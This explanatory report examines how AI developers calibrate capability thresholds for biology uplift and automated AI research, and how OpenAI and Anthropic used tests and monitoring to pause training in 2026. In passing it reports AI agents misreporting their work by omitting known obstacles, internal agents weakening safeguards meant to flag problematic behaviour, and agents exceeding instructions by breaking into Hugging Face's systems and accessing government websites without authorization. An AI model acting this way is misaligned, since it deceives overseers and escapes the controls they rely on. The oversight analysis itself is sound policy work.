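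The numbers in this example are invented. Five groups of 200 novices attempt the same harmless laboratory project. In the group with only the internet, 10% succeed. Each of the other four groups has the internet and a different model.

| Model | Benchmark score | Success with the model | Uplift | Uplift on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 12% | 2 points | 1 point |
| B | 40% | 13% | 3 points | 6 points |
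| C | 60% | 24% | 14 points | 11 points |
| D | 80% | 25% | 15 points | 16 points |

The straight line that fits best is

uplift = 0.25 × score − 4

If the developer will accept at most 10 points of uplift, the cutoff is a score of 56%, because 0.25 × 56 − 4 = 10.

That figure is much less certain than it looks. With 200 people in a group, each measured uplift has a margin of error of 6 to 7 points, so the 95% interval for the cutoff runs from about 36% to 83%. A score below 36% would be good evidence that the uplift is tolerable, and a score above 83% that it isn't. Three of the four scores in the table fall outside that range or close to its edges, but most new models would probably score inside it. Even this imprecise estimate took 1,000 participants, more than six times as many as in Active Site's laboratory trial.

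The interval also depends on the relation being a straight line, which is doubtful for a long project. Suppose a novice needs correct advice at each of ten steps, and one mistake ruins the attempt. If the model is right 70% of the time, the chance of ten correct answers is 0.7^10, or about 3%. At 80% it is 11%, and at 90% it is 35%. Each 10-point gain in accuracy adds more than the last, so a line fitted to weak models would badly underestimate a novice's chance of success with a strong one.

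Checking the line on a new model is a weak test, because only a very bad prediction would fail it. If a fifth model scores 70%, the line predicts an uplift of 13.5 points. Even if the line were exactly right, a new trial with 200 people per group could easily give a result anywhere from 6 to 21 points.

### Two warnings from real studies

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores predict what people achieve with a model's help. They gave 1,298 people in the UK everyday medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do. Some participants used one of three language models from 2024, and the others used whatever they would normally use at home. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was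 worse than the people without them.

The researchers compared these results with the models' scores on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. Across 30 combinations of model and scenario, the exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how well the models' users did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

Some of the models' knowledge was lost both when users wrote to the models and when they gave their answers. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% to 73% of all conversations, but many users then left it out of their answers.

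This is limited evidence against calibration, because most of the variation in the study came from the scenarios, and comparing three models of the same generation can't show whether a much better model would help people more. But the study shows that a model with a high benchmark score won't necessarily help people, even when the benchmark and the trial cover the same conditions.

The second warning comes from *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon study in which 527 non-experts wrote attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios, with or without an unreleased model. As an early warning sign, experts judged how often the model's instruction was as good as an expert teacher's. In all four areas, the rate exceeded 10%, the level set for concern, but the model gave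 what the study defined as material uplift only in the radiological scenario.

Experts rated the instruction as expert-level in 69% of chemical cases and 68% of radiological cases, but only the radiological results showed material uplift. A developer that had used one area to calibrate these ratings as a sign of uplift would have been wrong about the other.

However, the study defined material uplift strictly. The plans had to improve by at least a tenth of the scale on some measure, the improvement had to be statistically significant, and both conditions had to hold for people planning from scratch and for people revising an earlier plan. With about 45 people in most groups, the study could have missed moderate uplift in the other three areas. Gupta and colleagues also expect developers will have to recalibrate the cutoffs as models improve.

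### One benchmark, several kinds of uplift

The relation between score and uplift also depends on what people do in the trial. In the computer-based study by Scale AI and SecureBio, AI more than tripled novices' accuracy. In Active Site's laboratory study, AI made novices an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, though that effect was uncertain. Both studies used models from mid-2025, so similar benchmark scores would correspond to very different amounts of uplift in the two studies.

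If the developer's limit were a doubling of success, those models would already exceed a cutoff based on the computer study, but probably not one based on the laboratory trial. Both results are valid because the studies measured help with different parts of the work. A developer would need a separate curve, with its own trials, for each bottleneck in its threat model.

### Models that do better without their users

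In the computer-based study, models answering alone often beat novices who were using models, as Zhang and colleagues report.

| Test | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology questions | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Questions on human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best |

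In the last row, people and models appear to have done better together than either could alone. This result is less reliable because a few participants had found questions from that test posted online in full, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

For the molecular biology questions, a benchmark score of 49% overstates what these novices got from the models. A novice who copied the model's answers would also have scored about 49%, and participants who deferred more to the models did tend to score higher. Most tried to check the answers, but a beginner may reject correct advice as readily as wrong advice.

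The benchmark may therefore be a better guide to what people will achieve once they have learned to use the models. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. One complained that people confuse two questions: how well people use AI now, and how well they would use a newly released model after a few years of practice. A trial with today's novices measures the first, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know the second.

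The Active Site trial left some room for improvement of this kind. Participants had only four hours of training with language models, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, though a photograph could have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. The trial's co-author at METR adds that other people could take months to build tools that make a model more useful. However, Hong and colleagues found that participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. More practice with chatbots may not close the gap if people mainly need to see how something is done.

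A developer could estimate both answers by adding a group of people who are good at using AI but know no biology. Their results would give a second curve, probably above the ordinary novices' curve, and a cautious developer would base its cutoff on the higher one.

### Results about last year's models

Active Site's participants finished in August 2025, and the researchers published the results in February 2026, the same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. A curve that relies on such a trial ends at the models of mid-2025, so a developer has to extend it beyond the data to assess its newest model. A straight line would be least accurate in that extended range if advice has to be right at many steps in a row.

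*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. It counted 44% of the findings as expired, meaning that a fifth or less of the original effect remained, and another 34% as weakened. Most of the expired findings were about things that models used to get wrong. Evidence that a model gives novices bad advice will probably go out of date just as quickly.

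Queen and Zou could repeat the old tests because they needed only the models. Repeating an uplift study takes a new group of people, and people change between studies too. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that even the same participants would perform differently six months later because they would be more used to language models. The comparison group could also improve as AI spreads into ordinary software, which would shrink the measured uplift even if the model had become more dangerous.

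Models can change during a study. Another interviewee noticed that a publicly available model had begun to refuse more requests, although its name had not changed, and that the earlier version was no longer accessible. This is a particular problem for calibration because the benchmark score and the measured uplift may come from different models. Developers could prevent it by giving researchers access to a fixed version for the whole study.

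### Why novices failed in the laboratory trial

The small effect in the Active Site trial seemed to support the view that hands-on skill was the main barrier for novices. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, then used the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to find out where people had failed (*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, November 2026).

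They looked first at the DNA assembly task. In its first step, which required only a computer, participants had to pick the right materials from a list and choose a method for assembling them. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as correct. Only 12 went on to succeed, so 44 people appeared to have known what to use but failed at the practical work.

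However, many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed what each person used in the last attempt.

| People with models | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right materials | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | Not counted separately | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had made a choice that could not have worked, and the other 17 had made a workable one. The success rate at the practical stage could therefore have been as high as 12 out of 29, or 41%, compared with the 21% that the original count implied.

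This considerably changes the explanation for the failures, because on this task bad decisions stopped more people than poor manual technique did. The models contributed to those decisions. Hong and colleagues had already noted that the models often recommended the wrong materials, and the reanalysis shows how many attempts could not have succeeded even before the practical work began.

It also means better advice could matter a great deal. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope much better with badly written questions. If a newer model had led all 60 people to a workable choice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task. That is 32%, compared with about 18% of the internet group, which would have been an uplift of 14 points instead of the 3-point deficit in the actual trial.

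That is close to a best case, because the people who chose well despite poor advice were probably more capable than the rest. The others might have failed more often at the practical stage, though Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell whether the others would have failed anyway. The 41% comes from only 29 people, and its 95% interval runs from about 26% to 59%. More than half of those who made a workable choice still failed, so hands-on skill remained an obstacle.

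Tacit knowledge may be an obstacle that people can overcome with time. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the phrase "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, while diagnosing unfamiliar failures takes years. This is their judgment as experienced laboratory scientists at SecureBio, and they did not test it in an experiment. But one of Active Site's results fits it well. More than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, which experts had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor.

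If Jia and colleagues are right, the hardest barrier to overcome is judgment about what to do when something goes wrong. A model can put at least some of that judgment into words, so it would be a mistake to treat the failures of 2025 as a lasting limit on what written advice can do.

Only a new trial can show how much difference the newer models make. Novices might not ask about the step where they are going wrong, or might ignore a correct answer. They might also get further and then fail at a later step that hardly anyone reached in 2025.

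### Keeping the calibration up to date

One remedy is to run small trials often and pool the results. A single small trial is nearly useless for setting a cutoff. With 20 people in each group and success rates of 10% and 20%, the measured uplift has a margin of error of about 22 points. In the invented example, researchers could spread the 800 people with models over 16 models and still estimate the line almost as well. They would also see whether the line bends and how much uplift varies between models with the same score.

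A smaller trial does not take proportionately less effort. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the report on a small pilot, warns that such studies can take months to plan and run. For periods when developers need constant evidence, METR's co-author suggests getting around this with a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models appear. The laboratory and staff would stay in place, and steadily recruiting people to work without a model would reveal any change in the comparison group.

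Scoring partial progress gives more information per participant. In the Active Site trial, nine people completed all three core tasks, but nearly everyone completed some steps, so comparing steps would reveal a difference between models with far fewer participants. Researchers could also match each step to a test of the same ability. For example, a benchmark on choosing materials should predict success at that step better than a general biology score predicts success at a whole project.

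The reanalysis shows how badly calibration can go wrong when researchers define a step loosely. Researchers counted 56 successes when they treated a request that included the right materials as a correct choice, but 33 when they counted what people actually used. A developer that calibrated a benchmark against the higher figure would have concluded that the models of 2025 had already solved this step.

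The quickest remedy is to give new models the questions that participants asked in past trials. In the Active Site trial, the 77 participants with access to models sent an average of 23 messages a day over about 37 sessions, or roughly 65,000 messages in total. Experts could grade a new model's answers to a sample of these messages within days of its release. The messages come from real beginners, unlike most benchmark questions.

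Replaying works best for a participant's first question on a problem. After that, the recorded conversation no longer fits, because the new model's answer would have led to a different second question. Researchers could have another AI model play the novice and continue the conversation, but Bean and colleagues got misleading results when they tried this with their medical scenarios. The simulated users did better than real people on average, and their success at naming conditions in each scenario was unrelated to real users' success.

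Even a perfect set of replayed answers would measure only the model's advice, not how well people use it. In the medical study, the models mentioned a relevant condition about twice as often as their users reported one. Replaying is therefore most useful for deciding when to pay for the next trial. If a new model corrects most of the mistakes that stopped people in the last trial, the old result is no longer very reassuring, and the developer should strengthen its safeguards without waiting for the new trial to finish.

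## Testing for automated AI research

A developer can learn whether its models speed up AI research by watching its own staff use them. By contrast, biology tests have to be calibrated through slow and expensive trials with novices, because nobody can watch a real weapons project. Better models could help build still better ones. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that, according to some economic models, agents doing AI research could compress many years of progress into months. Developers would then have much less time to improve their safeguards between one model and the next, which is why this threshold bears most directly on a pause in training.

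### The wording of the thresholds

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to what those researchers could do in 2024.

A model meets the Critical threshold, which means fully automated AI research, if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or if it produces each new generation of models (a step like that from OpenAI's o1 to o3) five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework does not explain how a superhuman research scientist differs from today's models, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks. The condition about pace is clearer, but it would be confirmed late. If OpenAI waited three months to be sure that the pace was holding,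 it would already have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate.

Anthropic used to have two thresholds. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. The February 2026 rewrite left a single threshold, which is reached if AI could compress two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one. The later revision, described above, clarified that only overall progress counts.

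OpenAI's High threshold depends on how much help researchers get, while Anthropic's threshold depends on how fast the models improve. A company could cross OpenAI's threshold long before Anthropic's.

### Why faster coding may not speed up research

Suppose AI speeds up a share f of the work between an idea and a result by a factor of s, and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

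1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If coding takes 40% of research time and becomes eight times as fast, research as a whole becomes only 1.54 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise this only to 1.67, because researchers would still have to decide what to try next and wait for experiments to run.

A commenter on AI critic Gary Marcus's blog makes a similar objection to Anthropic's statement that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. More code doesn't necessarily mean more research progress, and some of it may be code nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

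OpenAI's researchers seem to have more experiments to run than computing power to run them. When new security restrictions cut the share of graphics processors available to Astra-class models by 59% in one week of August, other experiments took up about 85% of the freed capacity, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. It also reports a record number of experiments per active experimenter in August, but its supply of computing power had grown as well, so the record can't be attributed to the agents alone.

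### Research-engineering benchmarks

Benchmarks of research engineering count how many well-defined tasks a model can finish, such as fixing a training program or reproducing a published result. To put tasks of different lengths on one scale, METR proposed the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This is the length of task, measured by how long people typically need, that a model completes half the time. Researchers time skilled people on the tasks, run the model on them, and fit a curve such as

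p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With b = 1 and a horizon of 16 hours, the model completes 80% of four-hour tasks, but reaches 90% only on tasks of less than two hours. A researcher who needs reliable help would therefore get much less from this model than "16 hours" suggests.

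METR (2026) acknowledged in February that time horizons have a benchmark ceiling too, because the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

The choice of benchmark can change which model looks more dangerous. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index of overall capability, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1's 164. But Lee points out in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it trailed 164 to 167 on software engineering. The software engineering comparison is probably more relevant to how much a model could help with AI research.

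A test in OpenAI's 2025 system cards was closer to the company's own research. It used 20 real problems from inside the company, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day. Solving them would clearly be useful, but with only 20 problems, each additional success raises the score by five percentage points. As with most benchmarks, someone had also already identified the problems, which is often a large part of the work.

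### Success on real tasks

OpenAI can count how often agents succeed at the work its researchers actually give them. The figures come from an AI agent that classifies tasks by how long a person would need to do them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November results for tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
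|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

This is a large improvement on real work in seven months. But OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better models may not account for all of the increase.

Such a change could have a large effect, because success rates vary so much between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If researchers gave agents only these two kinds of task and raised the share of monitoring from 10% to 50%, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 52% with no improvement in the agents. The bias can also go the other way, because researchers who come to trust their agents may give them harder problems, which would hide some of the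 progress.

OpenAI's September analysis left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, which can skew the reported success rate. If agents clearly succeed at 40 of 100 tasks and clearly fail at 40, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, depending on the 20 uncertain tasks. Agents can also make their own work look better than it is. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

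The time a success saves depends on how long the researcher spends on instructions and checking. For a three-hour task that needs 20 minutes of the researcher's attention, a success rate of 23% saves about 21 minutes on average. Doubling the rate to 46% roughly triples the saving, to about 63 minutes. But if the researcher needs an hour and a half to check the result, delegation wastes time at either rate. In the six months before September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

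An agent can also do damage while completing a task, which a success rate doesn't measure. OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

### Staff surveys and the trials that check them

Researchers can judge things that a classifier would miss, such as whether an agent's suggestion kept them from pursuing a bad idea. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount.

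The headcount figure gives a rough estimate of uplift. If a team's output is proportional to its size, a team that loses 40% of its staff can maintain its output only if agents make each remaining person about 1.67 (1 / 0.6) times as productive. OpenAI's High threshold, equivalent to an extra engineer for every researcher, would mean doubled output if engineers and researchers were equally productive, and the break-even staff cut would then be 50%. The median researcher's answer therefore falls a little short of the threshold, or roughly meets it if an assistant is worth two-thirds of a researcher. This is a lot to infer from a hypothetical question.

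When Anthropic asked 16 of its staff how much Claude Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity, their estimates ranged from 30% to 700%.

METR's randomised trial of early 2025 is the best-known reason to distrust such estimates. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Before starting, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer when allowed to use AI.

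METR repeated the experiment with newer tools from the second half of 2025 and published the results in February 2026.

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later results point towards a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR thinks these results probably understate the benefit. 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and those were presumably the tasks where AI helped most. Like the biology trials, this trial had trouble keeping a comparison group that worked without AI, and the problem has surely worsened since.

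METR also tried a method that needs no comparison group. It had a language model read transcripts of seven staff members' coding sessions and estimate how long the work would have taken by hand. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. METR treats these figures as upper bounds because people use agents for jobs they would otherwise have skipped, and the transcripts don't cover the hours when no agent is running.

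The slowdown measured in early 2025 is a poor guide to current agents, which are far more capable. The more lasting finding is the gap between the developers' estimates of their speed and their measured times. A survey alone is a weak basis for a decision about a threshold, especially when the respondents own shares in the company.

### The measured pace of progress

Anthropic's threshold and one half of OpenAI's Critical threshold are about how fast models improve, so evaluators could try to measure that directly. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then, the highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this ability.

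The faster pace began with a new way of training and using models, at a time when coding agents could do very little research. A developer that looked only at these numbers might wrongly conclude that AI had more than doubled the speed of research. Because the index measures how fast progress is and not what causes it, it can't show on its own whether AI has crossed a threshold for automated research.

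So far, the index shows little sign of a further acceleration. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 two years later, a gain of 14 to 15 points a year. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and a point at the top of the scale may represent more ability than a point lower down. Progress might also have slowed without help from agents. Still, a dramatic speed-up by September 2026 would probably have been visible in the index.

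Epoch AI also cautions that the acceleration it found may be limited to programming and mathematics, where models can learn from huge numbers of attempts because computers can check the answers. Progress may have been slower in work that is harder to check, such as deciding which research is worth doing.

The other drawback is delay. If the pace doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the best model would be only 3.5 points above the old trend after three months, and the 90% interval for o1-mini's score alone is 5 points wide. Evaluators would probably need half a year and several new models to be confident of the change, and by then the company would have used the faster process to train its next model. The pace of progress is good for confirming that a threshold has been crossed, but a developer that wants to act in time also needs the earlier, less reliable signs.

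### Astra above the line, Sol below it

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. It rated both models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but rated only Astra High for self-improvement, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported. In July, none of the GPT-5.6 models had reached High for self-improvement, according to OpenAI.

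OpenAI called Astra its first "externally released" model to meet the threshold. The qualification matters because a model starts to speed up OpenAI's research as soon as staff can use it, which may be weeks or months before the public can. A decision about whether to release the model therefore comes too late to control its effect on research during that time.

The system card separates the evaluations used to assess the High level from those that are only informational. But the threshold is about what researchers achieve, so deciding whether a model has reached it takes judgment as well as test scores. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, presents the rating as an assessment that Astra's impact is like giving every researcher an extra engineer, in a passage quoted by the LessWrong user ptd (2026) in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform*.

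OpenAI's internal figures allow a rough check of Astra's rating. In mid-August, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. If an hour of an agent's time had been worth an hour of an engineer's, every researcher would already have had the equivalent of about three extra engineers, well above the threshold of one. OpenAI rated its models below High at that time, so it must have thought an agent's hour was worth much less. To reach the threshold with that much agent labour, an agent's hour would have to be worth about a third of an engineer's. By October, agents were completing 46% of the shorter tasks and 35% of the longer ones, so a third seems plausible, and so does the rating for Astra.

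The reason for drawing the line exactly between the two models is less clear. OpenAI describes Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. ptd cites figures from the testing company Artificial Analysis in which Astra scored 62.1 and Sol scored 57.3 at about a quarter of the cost. Sol's lower cost could make up for a good deal of the difference in ability, because a researcher could run four attempts with Sol for the price of one with Astra. If Astra completes 50% of some set of research tasks and Sol completes 30%, at least one of four independent attempts by Sol would succeed 76% of the time.

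In practice, attempts are not independent, and extra attempts help only if the researcher can tell which one worked. That is easy for a bug with a clear test but very hard for a proposed research direction, so the stronger model should keep its advantage there. OpenAI's rating is reasonable if skill at this harder-to-check work is what separates a highly capable engineer from one who is only quick. Either way, Sol's lower rating is little evidence of the pace of research at OpenAI, because staff there can use both models.

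Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting that Astra had reached High when it could have avoided the question. He is less impressed with OpenAI's response, which included closer monitoring and further alignment checks, and does not expect it to be enough if it mattered most.

The rating also depends heavily on OpenAI's own account. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in the system card for the earlier GPT-5.5. It argues that independent bodies should decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Outsiders would need unusual access to do this, because the best evidence is private research tasks and staff records. METR has since published an independent assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026, so such access is at least possible.

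OpenAI has proposed that all leading developers publish indicators of how far AI is speeding up their research. Rivals could trust one another's figures only if they agreed on which tasks to include, how to treat unclear outcomes and what counts as human intervention. Otherwise, one company could easily report 46% and another 30% for the same results.

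## Using a test result to halt training

A developer that wants to use test results to halt training needs a rule for when to stop. It can set a cutoff in advance and stop when a model reaches it. It can have a committee review the evidence and act whenever the committee can't rule out that the model is over the threshold. Or it can publish a report on the overall risk, in which case no result triggers anything automatically.

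### Cutoffs, committees and risk reports

| | Fixed cutoff | Committee that must rule the threshold out | Risk report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | High, once the cutoff is public | Moderate, since members may disagree about what counts as ruled out | Low |
| False alarms | Depend on the test and the cutoff | Frequent once models get near the threshold | Rare, because no result forces a halt |
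| Room for manipulation | Choice of test, effort put into elicitation | Choice of evidence and of members | Choice of emphasis and of what to redact |
| What an outsider can check | Whether the score reached the cutoff and training stopped | Whether the stated reasons are convincing | Whether the argument is convincing, but rarely whether the developer broke a promise |

The main advantage of a fixed cutoff is that it is predictable. If a developer promises to halt training at 62% on a named test, its rivals know that it must halt if the model scores 65%. But the developer must also halt if the test turns out to be too easy, and it can lower the score by giving the model fewer tokens or attempts. A committee can take a test's flaws into account, but it can also find reasons to dismiss results from a good test.

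A false alarm does far more harm when a test is used to halt training than when it is used as a filter. In the earlier worked example, 200 of 1,000 models were over the threshold. The table shows how many models each of two rules would halt.

| Rule | Dangerous models halted | Harmless models halted |
|---|---|---|
| Halt unless the model scores low on the rule-out evaluation | 190 of 200 | 480 of 800 |
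| Halt only if the model completes the rule-in evaluation | 80 of 200 | 16 of 800 |

The cautious rule misses only 10 dangerous models, but 72% of the models it halts are harmless, and a company that keeps halting harmless models will probably change the rule. The other rule halts few harmless models but misses 120 dangerous ones.

Some rules combine a fixed trigger with judgment. Under the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August 2026, a likely violation of a critical security boundary alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The teams don't have to prove that there is a danger, and the deadline prevents a long argument. By November, OpenAI also had an automatic version that stops a training job if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet, according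 to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

These rules work because a breach is fairly easy to recognise and stopping one job for an hour costs little. Recognising that a model could "significantly help" a novice is much harder, and halting a frontier training run is very expensive.

### How OpenAI paused and restarted training

OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 began with an accident in July, when agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. Much of what OpenAI then paused was reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from rewards for good results.

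| Date | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the incident | Stopped running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | The incident |
| The two weeks after the incident | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The incident, and later the early evidence about Astra |
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements | It could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability |
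| 18 August | Said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold | It wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs first |
| 28 August | Restarted a large run it had held back | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| 1 September | Announced that Astra met the Critical threshold | Further tests and expert assessments |

The decision of 7 August followed the second kind of rule. OpenAI acted because it could not rule out the threshold, and it published no score that triggered this conclusion. It restarted the run three weeks later because it had improved the safeguards, not because of a capability score, and it continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

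None of these announcements names who made the decision. OpenAI's framework assigns such decisions to its leadership, which presumably approved both the pause and the restart. OpenAI described the new requirements in general terms, such as stronger isolation and wider monitoring, but did not publish a checklist that outsiders could use to confirm that the run had met them by 28 August.

It is also unclear how these steps relate to the framework's rule that OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. But OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra, because some training and evaluations already met the new requirements. OpenAI may well have complied with the framework, since it had not yet rated the model Critical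 and was writing the new safeguards at the same time. But the large run restarted after 7 August, when OpenAI couldn't rule out the Critical level, and before the formal rating, and an outsider can't tell whether the rule applied from the first date or only from the second.

Capability tests played an even smaller part in OpenAI's other pauses in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks because staff had seen new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed. In September it paused training of its most advanced models after agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when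 we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Nobody outside the company could have predicted from that condition when training would resume.

These pauses show that a leading developer will accept expensive delays. They are weaker evidence that it would halt because of a test result alone, without an embarrassing incident to add urgency.

### Why Anthropic moved to risk reports

Anthropic's original 2023 policy relied on if-then commitments, which tied each capability threshold to a stricter set of safeguards. Anthropic moved away from this approach in February 2026, partly because its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also gave two reasons that had little to do with testing.

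One was that governments had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. The other was that a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the higher levels. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to comply with, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

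The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it calls nonbinding, and it promises to grade its own progress on them. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers its models' abilities, the threats and the safeguards together. In some circumstances outside experts must review the report with little or nothing redacted, although none of Anthropic's models required this when the policy came out.

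One objection is that this weakens the commitment just as it was about to become hard to keep. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have visibly broken its own rules if a model was over a threshold without the matching safeguards. Now it can describe the same gap in a risk report and keep training, except in the competitive situations where it still commits to a delay. Rivals have little reason to rely on a promise that a company can rewrite when keeping it becomes difficult.

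Anthropic's defence is reasonable for safeguards that no company could build alone. It would eventually have had to break a promise to put them in place, and an honest account of the gap is more useful than a rule that everyone expects to fail. The defence is less convincing for a halt, because Anthropic doesn't need anyone's help to stop training a model. Stopping while others continue would put it at a disadvantage, but that justifies making the promise conditional on what rivals do, not leaving out the trigger.

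The missing trigger mattered in August, when OpenAI announced its pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said that its commitment to scaling safely had not changed and that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. That may have been true, but without a trigger, outsiders could not tell what evidence would have led Anthropic to stop.

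### What a training halt would have to specify

Developers run most of their tests on nearly finished models, which is too late for a rule about halting training. Such a rule requires testing at set intervals while the model is still learning. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, while Anthropic's policy at the time used a fourfold increase. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* preferred the shorter interval. It noted that one important ability, learning a task from examples in the prompt, had emerged over a fivefold increase in compute, and argued that another ability could plausibly change the risk over a threefold increase or less. If an ability develops over a threefold increase, testing at every doubling ensures at least one test while it is developing,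 whereas testing at every fourfold increase could miss it until it has fully developed.

Developers can test often without running every test each time. *When training AI we should escalate the frequency of*, another forum post, suggests pausing a run to check how well the model predicts text, which takes little time and compute, and then running slower tests of real abilities, including dangerous ones. Reinforcement learning would need its own schedule, since a model can gain a great deal of ability at that stage without getting better at predicting text.

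The cutoff also needs a margin for progress between tests. If training continues while evaluators work, the margin has to cover that time too.

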